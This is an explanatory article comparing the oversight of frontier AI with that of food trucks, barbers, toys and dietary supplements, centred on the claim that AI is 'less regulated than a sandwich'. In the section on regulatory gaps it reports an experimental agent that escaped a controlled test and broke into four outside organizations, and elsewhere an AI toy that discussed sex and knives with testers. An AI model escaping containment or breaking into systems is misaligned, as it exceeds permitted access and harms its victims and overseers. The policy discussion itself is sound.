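# Is frontier AI less regulated than a food truck? Comparing oversight of advanced AI with ordinary consumer sectors

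## The claim that a sandwich is more regulated than AI

Since 2023 several well-known AI researchers, and more recently the president of Microsoft, have said that governments regulate advanced artificial intelligence less than they regulate a sandwich, a taco cart or a carton of milk. They are mostly referring to the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and to United States law. They make the comparison to argue for new AI law, but it is also a factual claim that anyone can check once its meaning is clear.

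### Where the line comes from

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, made an early version of this claim on September 12, 2023. At CogX, a technology festival in London, he asked the audience whether they would board a plane that nobody had tested, then added, "Even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems," according to Taylor's *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree* (2023).

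At the time, there was little AI law to compare with the rules for sandwiches. The White House had published a nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the previous fall. Over the summer, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had agreed to follow safety rules brokered by the Biden administration, but these had no legal force. Britain's government had proposed a "pro-innovation" approach, but there was no statute, and the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. Russell made an exception for China, which had already introduced rules for generative AI, but said the US and the UK had "no red lines whatsoever." If he meant binding law written specifically for AI, he was right about both countries. He left out the general law of fraud, negligence and data protection, which applied to AI companies then and still does.

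Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research underlies much of modern AI, brought the comparison to a larger audience in a TED talk on April 8, 2025. In the talk, Bengio (2025), *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, he said that companies were spending billions on machines smarter than people while "we still don't know how to make sure they won't turn against us." Video Highlight's summary, also titled *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, paraphrases him as saying that a sandwich has more regulation than AI. At the time, this described the United States better than the EU. The EU had already enacted its AI Act, though the duties for general-purpose models would not start until that August. In the United States, the nearest thing to a frontier AI statute was SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Bengio had defended the bill a month earlier in Fortune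 (2024), arguing that a gridlocked Congress made state action "indispensable."

The most specific version appeared two months later in an Albany newspaper, the Times Union. In *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence* (2025), Lionel Levine, a Cornell mathematician who teaches and researches AI safety, wrote that a New York street vendor needs a license, a food safety course and a Department of Health inspection before selling a plate of tacos, but a company with enough money and talent could train a powerful AI model "without even writing a safety plan." New York's legislature was then considering the RAISE Act, which its sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, promoted in *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now* as a way to ensure that leading developers have such a plan. Because Levine named particular requirements, his claim is easy to check. It was accurate for the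 United States in June 2025, but since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to write and publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit severe risks from their models.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, makes this claim with a story. At the World Economic Forum on January 22, 2026, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026), he described a café owner who cannot sell his first sandwich because the health inspector has found 53 rats in the kitchen. The owner tells the inspector not to worry, because he will sell AI girlfriends to 12-year-olds instead, or build superintelligence. Tegmark used the sandwich shop again in a video for The Economist in June and in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* in late July. In the July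 version, there are 18 rats, the owner's plans also include an AI that can make bioweapons for terrorists, and the inspector has to reply, "OK, Max, that's all legal."

The story is weaker evidence than it sounds. A health inspector has no authority over software, but he has none over untested pills either, and selling those is a crime. The comparison depends on whether some other official could have stopped the owner. Tegmark made a stronger argument at the Forum about drug companies. They may not sell a drug until they have run a clinical trial, even when the suspected harm is suicidal thoughts in teenagers, which people also attribute to chatbots.

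In October 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar comparison on a BBC podcast, saying that "your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI" and that every carton of milk in a grocery store faces safety rules and inspection. Reuters reported the remark in *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026). Smith spoke a month after the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models, according to *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026). He called voluntary pledges a good step but no longer enough.

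The speakers do not all compare the same things. A sandwich, a carton of milk and a washing machine are products, while a sandwich shop and a taco cart are businesses. Food authorities license and inspect the cart, but nobody approves each taco. For AI, Russell spoke of systems, Levine of a model and Tegmark of an industry. A country could inspect the company, test each model before release, or regulate only the products built on the model. Each approach would look like strict regulation to one of these speakers and like no regulation to another.

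The claim is more plausible in some countries than in others. Tegmark made it only about America, and told Democracy Now! that China had already cracked down harder on its companies, citing its rule that AI-generated content must carry a label. President Trump had said that same week that China had "virtually no controls." Tegmark was closer to the truth on this point, since the labeling rule exists.

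### Frontier models and their makers

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which its developer runs vast amounts of text, images and other data through the program and adjusts billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks, such as drafting a contract, translating a letter or writing software. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Few companies do this because training costs so much. The best known in the United States are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the Chinese firms close behind include DeepSeek and Moonshot.

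"Highest level of capability" is hard to define in a statute, and the level keeps changing, so legislators have mostly used training compute thresholds instead. A training compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations in training above which a law applies. The EU sets it at 10^25 and California at 10^26, ten times as many. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about four months to reach the EU threshold and a little over three years to reach California's. Developers reach them sooner by running many thousands of specialized chips at once. Legislators chose this proxy for capability largely because a company can know the number of operations in advance.

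A model is different from the products built on it. One frontier model may sit behind a chatbot, a coding tool and an agent, which is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing the web or running commands on a computer. A companion chatbot for teenagers may run on a modest model far below either threshold. Tegmark's story therefore conflates two subjects. The AI girlfriend is a consumer product that might have nothing to do with frontier models, whereas help with bioweapons is one of the hazards that worry people about frontier models in particular. A law written to address one can easily fail to cover the other.

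### Three readings of the claim

"Less regulated than a sandwich" can mean that AI has fewer rules, that AI needs no permission before sale, or that AI has too few rules for the danger it poses. Speakers often switch between these claims, but evidence that would settle one does little to settle the others.

Smith's remark about washing machines is about the number of rules, so testing it means making an inventory on both sides. The result depends on what one counts, since a food code might be one rule or several hundred. It also depends on whether one includes law that applies to everybody. Software Engineering Daily's *AI Regulation and What Every Tech Company Should Know* (2026), an interview with the data lawyer Shannon Yavorsky, describes overlapping privacy, cybersecurity, consumer protection, employment and intellectual property laws that bind AI companies, although the United States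 has no federal counterpart to the EU's act. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that AI companies are asking to be let out of law they already face, through immunity from the rules against collusion, a regulator of their own, and preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.

If Teachout is right, it is wrong to call AI lawless. Her point weakens the comparison with food less, because a sandwich shop is also subject to general law, including employment law, taxes and liability for negligence. Any difference in regulation must therefore come from rules written for the particular trade.

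Levine and Tegmark emphasize permission, meaning what a vendor must have before selling anything. Their claim would be false in any country where a statute or agency requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, however many or few other rules that country has. Bengio (2025) takes the same kind of position in a second talk that spring, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. He told the audience that companies will say their agents are safe, but that the point of evaluating risk is that "the developer needs to demonstrate" it.

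Privacy law scholar Daniel Solove (2026) observes in *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King* that tigers have a lot in common with AI but face far more regulation, and asks why companies may experiment with such a dangerous technology under hardly any controls. He cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which warns that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning is some evidence of how large a loss the company can imagine, but poor evidence of how likely that loss is, since companies going public have strong legal reasons to list whatever might go wrong.

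Showing that AI has too few rules for its hazard requires an estimate of the hazard, some reason to think that rules would reduce it, and a principle for how strictness should rise with danger. The policy argument is about that principle, which cannot be derived by counting statutes. People accept that a chess club has fewer rules than a sandwich shop, but they would be alarmed by a nuclear reactor with only twice as many. Likewise, whether frontier AI has more or less law than a food truck does not show whether it has enough.

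### The parts of a regulatory regime

Comparing AI with a food truck, or with anything else, requires a common list of what regulators do. Six parts cover most of it.

| Part | What it involves | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | An authority must agree before the activity starts | A new driver passes a test and gets a license |
| Standards | Requirements that a product or business has to meet | A building code fixes the height of a balcony railing |
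| Inspection or testing | Someone checks the real thing against the standard | An inspector examines an office elevator at set intervals |
| Incident reporting | The business tells an authority about defined harms or near-harms | An airline notifies accident investigators of a crash |
| Power to stop sale | An authority can halt trade or withdraw a product | An official seals a gas pump that gives short measure |
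| Penalties or liability | The wrongdoer pays a fine, or compensates the injured | A careless driver pays a pedestrian's hospital bills |

A regulatory regime can be strong in one part and lack another. Without inspection, compliance with standards depends on the honesty of the business, and inspectors who cannot close a business can only ask it to comply.

People who agree that a sandwich is more regulated than AI want different parts of this list. In 2023, Russell proposed that governments ban certain behaviors, such as an AI system copying itself or breaking into someone's computer, and punish a breach with immediate removal from the market and a fine of 10 percent of annual revenue. His proposal includes a standard, a power to stop sale and a penalty, but no license, despite his question about the untested plane. Levine complained about the lack of a written plan, which is a modest standard.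 Tegmark wants AI companies to meet safety standards before they release anything, as drug makers do. Smith, as Constantin reports, asked for an emergency brake on AI that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure, a duty to report incidents, and a decision on whether government evaluators should sign off on frontier models before release. He called the sign-off the biggest and most important of his measures.

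Smith's sign-off is prior approval, meaning a seller must get an authority's permission before selling or operating. The seller has to wait for that permission and normally has to produce the evidence. Under after-the-fact enforcement, the seller can start without permission and faces penalties, lawsuits or recalls after a breach or harm. Many trades are subject to both. A driver, for example, needs a license to start and can still get a speeding ticket later.

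Penalties after the fact can be stricter than prior approval. A permit that any applicant can get for a small fee requires almost nothing of a company, whereas a credible threat of a fine worth a tenth of its revenue might change how it designs everything it sells. Regulatory stringency therefore means both how much the rules require of those they cover and how likely regulators are to enforce them. Two cities with identical food codes differ in stringency if one employs forty inspectors and the other two.

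Regulatory gaps can also be divided into gaps in the text and gaps in enforcement. A coverage gap is a hazard that no rule covers, and Smith's call for incident reports is an attempt to close one. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an experimental agent had escaped a controlled test and hacked into other companies. Tegmark said on Democracy Now! that the agent had worked at its task for four and a half days and got into four outside organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Smith wants a legal duty to tell the victims of such a break-in, like the existing duty after a data breach. A legislature can create that duty with a short provision where it doesn't yet exist.

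An enforcement gap is harder to close because the rule already exists, but nobody has the staff, information or power to apply it. Tegmark remarked in the same interview that New Yorkers could go back to worrying about salmonella if the city got rid of its food inspectors. The food code would still be in force, but no inspectors would be there to apply it. AI regulators may lack expertise. Roeland Decorte, who runs a company that uses AI to extract health data from sound, told Taylor in 2023 that regulators "will never have the expertise" to know what is in an individual algorithm. "Never" looks too strong now that Britain has an AI Security Institute whose testers Smith considers the best in the world. But expertise in one institute does not give an inspector elsewhere access to a model or the authority to keep it off the market.

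## How a food truck is licensed, inspected and closed

Levine said a New York taco vendor needs a license, a food safety course and a health inspection, and all three are real requirements. He left out the permit for the truck itself, which is the hardest to get because the law limits how many the city may issue. Many American cities have no such limit, so New York is a demanding case to compare with AI. Before selling tacos from a truck there in December 2026, a vendor has to satisfy the state tax department, the motor vehicle department and three city agencies.

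### From idea to first sale

The owner first gets a state certificate to collect sales tax, which the city requires before it accepts any other application. The owner then applies for a vendor license, a photo badge that costs $50 and lasts two years, according to NYC Business' *Mobile Food Vending License*. Applicants must pay any outstanding fines, then apply in person with identification and proof of address. There is no waiting list. Everyone who works on a truck needs the badge, even an employee who helps out for one day.

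Applicants must pass an exam to get the badge. NYC Business' *Food Protection Course for Mobile Vendors* describes eight hours of classes over two days, in English or Bangla, for $53. Those who fail can retake the course as many times as they like, but must pay each time. The badge arrives by mail about a week after they pass, and they can't start work until then. A cook can therefore start working legally within a few weeks, but only on someone else's truck.

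The owner also needs a supervisory license to run a truck on the public street. The city gives these licenses only to individuals, and each one lets its holder apply for a single truck or cart permit. Someone with a supervisory license must be on board whenever the truck is open. The Health Department offers the licenses only to people on waiting lists it drew up in 2022.

Applicants who reach the top of a waiting list must then complete more paperwork, according to NYC Business' *Mobile Food Vending Unit Permit (Full-Term)*. They must show workers' compensation and disability insurance, or a form proving that the business has no employees, and swear that they hold no other permit for public space. A two-year permit to prepare food on board costs $200, which brings the three main fees to $303. NYC Business also lists an unexplained charge of $438 every two years. If the truck does not pass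 inspection within six months of the application, the application is void.

The owner also needs a contract with a commissary, a facility with its own health permit where vendors store, clean and restock their trucks. Parking a food truck at home overnight is illegal. The NYC Department of Small Business Services' *Street Vending in NYC* says that a truck must return to its commissary at least once a day, and that the commissary must log each visit under the truck's permit or decal number. An owner who changes commissaries must give the Health Department the new contract within 10 days.

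For the pre-permit inspection, the owner brings the truck to a city facility in the Bronx, where inspectors check how it is built. The NYC Health Department's rules, *Mobile Food Vending*, require a taco truck to have a drinking water tank of at least 40 gallons, mechanical ventilation, and a partition between the driver's seat and the kitchen. It also needs a flat metal space 14 inches square, next to the service window, for its permit decal and letter grade. Approval covers only the truck as inspected, so an owner who makes a material alteration, or switches from selling packaged food to preparing food, must have the truck inspected again.

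### The cap on permits

New York capped food cart permits at about 3,000 in 1983, and holders began renting theirs out, although the city forbids it. Morad Nawar, who has run a cart in Manhattan for 17 years, pays about $10,000 a year to use someone else's permit, according to *NYC street vendors set to receive new permits under first expansion* (Wuthmann, 2026). That is roughly a hundred times what the city charges. Almost all of the difference is due to the cap, since Nawar would have to follow food safety rules, such as keeping his chicken hot, under any permit.

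A 2021 law was supposed to ease the shortage by adding 4,450 licenses over several years, according to the NYC Public Advocate. By May 2025 the Health Department had issued only 823 supervisory licenses, and just 382 of those had led to permits, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Department of Health and Mental Hygiene testimony on street food vending enforcement* (2025). At that hearing, the department supported issuing more licenses but opposed abolishing the cap, partly because it doubted there was enough commissary space.

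The City Council voted 39 to 9 for a much larger expansion in December 2025. Mayor Eric Adams vetoed it on his last day in office, and the New York City Council (2026) overrode the veto on January 29. Local Law 54 of 2026 requires the Health Department to offer 2,200 more supervisory licenses a year for five years, starting on July 1, 2026. Of these, 1,500 are for the boroughs outside Manhattan, 500 for the whole city, and 200 for veterans and people with disabilities.

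New York City's street vendor reform greatly raises the cap on permits but doesn't remove it, so Immigration Research Initiative's *New Street Vendor Reforms Will Dramatically Increase Licenses in NYC* (2026) overstates the change when it describes the cap as removed. Officials counted just over 5,800 permits of all types in March, according to Norwood News' *NYC Health Dept Now Accepting New Mobile Food Vending Applications*. 6sqft's *NYC street vendor advocates push to lift cap on licenses* (2026) reports that the total should reach nearly 17,000 by 2031.

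A newcomer will still have to wait to sell food on the street. *Thousands more NYC street vendors will be able to operate legally* reported that 5,236 people were on the food vendors' waiting list shortly before the Council vote. The city is now offering them 2,000 licenses a year, so clearing the list could take more than two years, and the Health Department will open new lists only after that. A newcomer could start years sooner on private property with the owner's agreement, because the restricted area permit described in the NYC Health Department's *Mobile Food Vendors* has no cap and no waiting list.

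Many vendors have gone without a permit. In 2024, the Immigration Research Initiative estimated that three quarters of the city's food vendors could not get one, according to Norwood News' *Council Passes Street Vending Bill Package Adams Vetoes Bills*. The police and the Sanitation Department wrote nearly twice as many tickets to street vendors in 2024 as in 2023, Wuthmann reports. The police were still issuing criminal summonses for vending in November 2026, eight months after a change in the law, according to City Limits' *Eight Months After Policy Change, NYPD Still Doling Out Criminal Summonses* (2026).

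The rules for permitted vendors are strict, but most food vendors had no permit. The city partly created this enforcement gap. The Health Department puts letter grades on permit decals and tracks trucks with a device it installs at the pre-permit inspection, so a vendor with no permit has neither a grade nor a tracking device.

### Who writes the food standards

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a model set of rules for restaurants, shops and food trucks called the Food Code. It has no legal force by itself. States, counties and cities adopt it, often with changes, and their own inspectors enforce it.

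The most important numbers in the code are holding temperatures, because bacteria multiply quickly in food that is neither cold nor hot. Under the FDA's model code, vendors must keep cold food at 41°F or below and hot food at 135°F or above. New York City uses 41°F and 140°F. The Nassau County Department of Health, just east of the city, requires cold food to be below 45°F and hot food above 140°F, so sour cream held at 43°F would violate the rules in Queens but not in Nassau. New York State was slow to adopt the federal model. Schenectady County Public Health Services (2024) was still accepting its own training certificate from food truck operators until the state adopted the code.

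Anybody can check the standard, which matters more than these differences. An inspector with a thermometer can tell in a few seconds whether a tray of beef is at 140°F, and the vendor can check the same way beforehand. The city requires vendors to keep a thermometer on board for that purpose.

### Inspections, grades and closure

New York City's Health Department must inspect every truck at least once a year, and it also responds to complaints, according to its *What Mobile Food Vendors Should Know*. Inspectors arrive unannounced and find the truck through its location device. Removing or tampering with the device is a violation. When the department introduced the system, it promised to delete the location data within 24 hours, according to NY1's *Health Department publishes rules for mobile food vendor vendor letter grading system* (2018).

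The inspector adds up points for violations, and a lower score is better. A total of 0 to 13 earns an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C. The NYC Health Department's *Self-Inspection Worksheet for Mobile Food Vending Units* lists the points for each violation at up to five levels of severity. Hot food held below 140°F, for example, adds 7 to 10 points at the first four levels and 28 at the fifth.

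A few small faults can put a truck over the 13-point limit for an A. A truck with a minor case of lukewarm food (7 points) and no thermometer (5) has 12 points, which is still an A. If it also lacks a "wash hands" sign (2), it has 14 points and is over the limit.

This worksheet slightly complicates Tegmark's story about the rats. Evidence of rats carries as few as 5 points, so a truck that has them can still get an A. The city also does not class it among the public health hazards that a vendor must correct immediately, which include storing raw meat on the truck and handling food while ill with a contagious disease. But a severe infestation, which 53 rats would presumably be, carries 28 points.

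A truck that scores 14 or more, enough for a B or C, keeps its previous grade until a second inspection, which gives the owner time to fix the problems. Under the rules reproduced by American Legal Publishing, the inspector posts a "grade pending" card if the second score is also 14 or more. The owner can contest the findings before a city tribunal. Customers can look up the details online, according to the NYC Health Department.

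Some faults require a food truck to close immediately, such as running out of drinking water, which leaves its workers unable to wash their hands. The inspector does not need to show that anyone has fallen ill, and the owner has a right to a hearing only after the closure.

Fines, the milder penalty, generally range from $200 to $2,000 per violation under the city's Health Code. For some first violations, owners can avoid the fine by proving they have fixed the problem. The permit holder is liable even if an employee made the mistake. Unpaid fines can block renewal of the permit, which may be a bigger threat than the fine to an owner who waited years for the permit. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 431* (2024), the 2026 law raised the penalties for standing in the wrong place and lets the city suspend or revoke a license after three violations of certain time and place rules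 within a year.

### Safety, the street and competition

Of these rules, only those on temperatures, the exam, the water tank and the commissary protect people from bad food. Under separate fire safety rules, a truck may carry two propane tanks of up to 100 pounds each, and only a person with a Fire Department certificate may connect them.

Other rules allocate space on crowded streets. Trucks may not sell from metered parking spaces or bus stops, and they must stay at least 10 feet from crosswalks and subway entrances and 20 feet from building entrances and sidewalk cafés. The 20-foot rule keeps doorways clear, but it also shields cafés from cheaper competition, and its text does not show which purpose mattered more to its drafters.

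The truck owners' trade group took a similar position. Ben Goldberg, who founded the New York Food Truck Association, said in 2017 that trucks should meet the same food safety rules as restaurants, including letter grades, according to QNS, a Queens news outlet. But he objected to the "onerous" permitting process for employees.

The clearest examples of rules against competition come from other cities. Chicago prohibited food trucks from parking within 200 feet of a restaurant's entrance and made them carry a GPS device so that officials could check. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that has challenged such rules around the country, sued on behalf of Laura Pekarik, who sold cupcakes from a truck. Its lawyers argued that a city has no legitimate reason to protect one group of sellers from another. Chicago replied that restaurants pay property taxes and give neighborhoods stability,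 so it could fairly balance their interests against those of the trucks. The Illinois Supreme Court sided with the city in 2019, but it asked only whether the rule was reasonably connected to a legitimate aim. That test is easy to pass, so the ruling doesn't show that restaurants needed the protection.

*Food Truck Truth* (2022), a report by the Institute for Justice, used county-level census data and found that restaurant numbers did not fall after food trucks multiplied. The institute is a party to the dispute, and county data are too coarse to show whether a truck hurts the diner it parks beside. Even so, the cities that impose these rules ought to have evidence that trucks harm restaurants, and Chicago won its case without having to produce much.

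### How much the rules differ between cities

The best-known attempt to measure food truck regulation is *Food Truck Nation* (2018), by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation, a charity affiliated with the country's largest business lobby. The report compiled the rules in 20 cities, surveyed 288 food truck owners, and ranked the cities by how hard it was to get permits, comply with restrictions and operate a truck. On average, an owner had to complete 45 government procedures over 37 business days and spend $28,276 on permits, licenses and ongoing legal compliance in the first year.

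Cities vary widely around these averages. Portland, Denver and Orlando were the easiest cities for food trucks, and Boston, Washington and San Francisco were the hardest. Permits and licenses alone cost more than $17,000 in Boston and less than $1,000 in Indianapolis. Food safety risks are unlikely to differ that much between the two cities, so most of the gap presumably comes from other things, such as the price of parking.

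The figures are eight years old and come from an organization that generally wants fewer rules. Counting procedures also gives a one-page form the same weight as a kitchen inspection. The study is good evidence that starting a food truck in a typical large American city takes weeks of paperwork, but weaker evidence about how much of that paperwork is unnecessary.

More recent reports suggest that owners still object most to the street rules. *Food Truck Owners Say the Food Was Never the Hard Part* (Smith, 2026) collects disputes over closing times or operating rules from Milwaukee, Charlotte and Nampa, Idaho. Milwaukee repealed its downtown food truck curfew after a lawsuit. These disputes come from local news stories, not a survey, and owners who are content with their city rarely make the news.

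European Union hygiene rules make it easier to start a food truck than New York's do, because they rely less on permission beforehand and more on inspection after opening. Under Regulation 852/2004, which sets hygiene rules for food businesses in every member state, a food truck owner must notify the national or local authority so that it can register the business. Prior approval is required mainly for businesses that handle animal products, such as slaughterhouses and dairies, or where national law requires it. The owner must still have clean water, a way to wash hands and a written system for identifying and controlling hazards, and officials can inspect and close the truck. Cities may also require permits for using the street.

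### Whether inspections and grades prevent illness

The evidence that inspections make people healthier is weaker than one might expect. In the most famous study, from 2003, the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent after Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display letter grades in 1998.

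A 2019 reanalysis by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader cast doubt on that result. They found that a salmonella outbreak had pushed up hospital admissions in Southern California shortly before the grades began, so admissions would have fallen afterward anyway. Once they accounted for the outbreak, they could not detect any effect of the grades on illness.

New York's restaurant grades, which began in 2010, have a somewhat better record. Melissa Wong and colleagues found in 2015 that restaurants became more likely to score in the A range on their first inspection, though this measures compliance, not health. Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg compared salmonella infections in the city with those in the rest of the state and reported in 2018 that the city's rate fell about 5 percent a year faster after grading began. But many other things changed in the city over those years,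 and this comparison can't separate their effects from the effect of grading.

All of these studies measure what posting a grade adds to a system that already has inspections. The effect of inspections themselves is much harder to measure, because few places in rich countries go without them. Timothy Jones and colleagues found in 2004 that Tennessee restaurants linked to outbreaks had received about the same scores as other restaurants, so an inspector's score is a poor guide to where the next outbreak will happen. But inspectors had visited all of those restaurants, so the study cannot show how many more people would have become ill without inspections.

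## How barbers, toys, supplements and cosmetics are regulated

A New York food truck needs permission before it opens and faces inspections afterward. Other ordinary trades are regulated differently. American states license barbers but don't approve individual haircuts. A toy maker needs no license, but an independent laboratory has to test the toy before it goes on sale. Companies can usually start selling vitamins or face cream without asking any authority whether the product is safe.

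The table applies the six parts of a regulatory regime to these four trades under US law.

| Part | Barbers | Children's toys | Dietary supplements | Cosmetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | State license for each barber | No license, but the toy must pass a laboratory test | None, though some new ingredients need 75 days' notice | None, except for most color additives |
| Standards | Training and sanitation rules | Measurable limits for each hazard | Rules on manufacturing and labels, and a general duty to sell safe products | A general duty to sell safe products, with records to support it |
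| Inspection or testing | State inspectors visit shops | Accepted laboratories test before sale and periodically afterward | Federal inspectors visit factories | Federal inspectors can visit factories |
| Incident reporting | Usually no duty | Within 24 hours | Serious harm within 15 business days | Serious harm within 15 business days |
| Power to stop sale | Suspension or loss of the license | Recall | Recall, or a ban on an ingredient | Recall, or suspension of the factory's registration |
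| Penalties or liability | Fines and lawsuits | Fines of up to $17.15 million, and lawsuits | Seizure, prosecution and lawsuits | Seizure, prosecution and lawsuits |

### Barbers

All states and the District of Columbia require barbers to have a license. In Texas, applicants must be at least 17 and complete 1,000 hours at a licensed school, according to the state licensing department's guide *Apply for a Class A Barber License*. Students can take a written exam after 900 hours, and a practical exam once they have passed the written one and finished the course. The department also checks their criminal records. The license costs $50 and lasts two years.

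The Texas barber course is 125 times as long as the eight hours of classes New York City requires taco vendors to take. Spoiled chicken is surely more dangerous than a bad shave, so the length of training is a poor measure of how dangerous a job is.

The best-known survey of such rules is *License to Work*, by the Institute for Justice, which sued Chicago over its food truck rules. The third and latest edition, published in November 2022, covers 102 lower-income occupations. According to the Institute for Justice's *Results*, the average barber spends 319 days on required education and experience, takes two exams and pays $167 in fees. An entry-level emergency medical technician spends 36 days on required education and experience.

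The Institute for Justice's *Questionable Burdens*, a chapter of the same study, argues that trades such as barbering must be overregulated, since nobody has reason to think emergency technicians are underregulated. The claim about technicians needs its own evidence, because the same numbers would be consistent with technicians getting too little training. Technicians also work under a doctor's protocols, which a count of training days leaves out. But some of the rules for barbers are hard to defend on safety grounds. For example, fourteen states require barbers to have finished high school, although high schools don't teach students to disinfect razors.

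State requirements for barbers range from 68 days in New York to 896 in Nevada, and fees from $25 in Washington to $500 in Kentucky, according to the Institute for Justice's *Barber Licensing*. The New York figure looks too low, since most people there need to work as an apprentice for two years before the exam, according to NYC Business' *Barber (Master) License*. The institute may have counted a quicker route, so its figures for single states are best read as rough estimates. They are also old, since its researchers collected them between February 2020 and March 2022.

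The institute also analyzed thousands of health inspections in four states to test whether longer training makes shops cleaner (Wimer, 2025, *New Study Shows That Heavier Licensing Burdens Do Not Improve Health*). Barbershops in Mississippi, which required 1,500 hours of school, did no better than those in Alabama, which required 1,000. Nail salons in Connecticut, which did not license manicurists from 1980 to 2021, did as well as those in New York, which required 250 hours.

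The institute campaigns against licensing, and inspection results measure how clean a shop is rather than how often customers get hurt. The barbershop comparison also tests only the effect of an extra 500 hours of training, since both states required at least 1,000. The nail salon comparison is more informative because Connecticut required no training. But inspectors visited salons in both states, so the result suggests that a trade with inspections may not also need licenses. It provides little evidence about a trade that has neither.

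Idaho and North Carolina still license barbers, but both loosened their licensing rules slightly in 2026. Since July 1, Idaho has let barber students take their exam after completing 80 percent of the required hours, according to Associated Skin Care Professionals' *New Idaho Law Speeds Up Testing for Students*. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Regulatory Reform Act of 2026* (2026) removed the license requirement for people who only shampoo or blow-dry hair and who work outside barbershops and salons.

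### Children's toys

Toys have the most detailed product standard of the four. In 2007, companies recalled millions of toys, many of them coated with lead paint. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which made a voluntary standard, ASTM F963, mandatory. ASTM International, a private body whose committees include manufacturers, writes the standard, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces it. Toys made since April 20, 2024, must meet the 2023 version.

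A laboratory can measure whether a toy meets most of the requirements. CPSC's *Toy Safety* describes tests in which a laboratory deliberately mistreats a toy, then examines it and any parts that came off. If a magnet small enough to swallow comes loose, its strength must be below a set limit, because strong magnets can attract each other through the walls of a child's intestine. A pompom that comes off must be too big to fall through a hole 1.75 inches wide. If a block three quarters of an inch square fits through the gap in a toy steering wheel, a much larger block must also fit, so that a child's jaw cannot get stuck.

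Under federal law, a laboratory accepted by the CPSC must test nearly every product designed for children 12 or younger. The CPSC has accepted more than 600 laboratories worldwide, according to its *Third Party Testing Guidance*. The manufacturer or importer chooses one and, if the toy passes, issues a certificate that it complies. A material change, such as a new paint, requires another test and a new certificate, and toys in continuous production also need periodic tests. Since July 8, 2026, importers have had to file their certificates electronically with US customs.

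This is a third-party audit, meaning a check by an independent body, and no official approves the toy. The government decides which tests a toy must pass and who may run them, but it doesn't have to examine every toy itself. The arrangement depends on a standard that the laboratories can apply, and the toy standard covers only hazards its writers thought of.

Toy regulation is one of the stricter consumer regimes, but toys with built-in chatbots show how it can miss a new hazard. In November 2025, the consumer group PIRG reported that an AI teddy bear called Kumma had discussed sex with the group's testers and told them where to find knives. A laboratory would have tested the bear's seams and battery compartment, but the federal toy standard has no section on conversation.

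A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must also tell the CPSC within 24 hours of learning that a product may have a defect that could cause substantial injury, even if nobody has been hurt. A company that isn't sure whether it must report may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. If a child chokes on a small part of a toy and needs medical treatment, the company must report that too. Companies may not fire employees for telling the government about a violation.

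The fines for late reporting are large enough to matter to a big company. Mondaq's *CPSC Compliance* puts the maximum at $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations, and reports at least five penalties above $15 million since 2023.

Enforcement has been less secure than the rules. The CPSC lost its quorum, the minimum number of commissioners it needs to act, in 2025. Two commissioners voted to delegate nearly all of its authority to the chairman, and one of them resigned that August. As of April 2026, no court had ruled on whether the delegation was legal, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The agency regained its quorum on September 8, 2026, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

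Former employees fear that more than a year of cuts has left the CPSC weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*. The CPSC points to an October 2026 report in which its inspector general credited the leadership with better management. Both could be right, since a better-run agency can still have too few people. Laboratory tests continue either way because the companies pay for them, which makes the toy regime less vulnerable to budget cuts than one that relies on government inspectors.

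The European Union relies more on the maker. Under its 2009 Toy Safety Directive, a manufacturer assesses the hazards, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration that the toy complies and attaches the CE mark. It needs an outside body to examine the toy only if it hasn't followed recognized European standards, or if those standards don't cover all of the toy's hazards. A European company can therefore sell many ordinary toys based on its own tests, which an American company is not allowed to do. A new regulation that bans more chemicals and requires a digital passport for each toy took effect in January 2026, but most of its requirements will not apply until August 2030.

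### Dietary supplements

Dietary supplements are products people swallow to add vitamins, minerals, herbs or similar substances to their diet. The law treats them as a kind of food, though they may look exactly like medicines. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 gave the FDA no authority to approve supplements before sale. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Dietary Supplements*, a company generally does not have to show the agency its evidence of safety, even after the product is on the market. The FDA often doesn't know a new supplement exists, so it cannot keep a complete list.

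Supplement makers must also register their factories before starting work, follow good manufacturing practices and list every ingredient on the label. No rule limits serving size, beyond the general duty to sell a safe product. A company may say that a pill supports healthy joints if it has evidence for the claim and prints a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated the claim. If the company says that the pill cures arthritis, the pill legally becomes a drug and needs approval.

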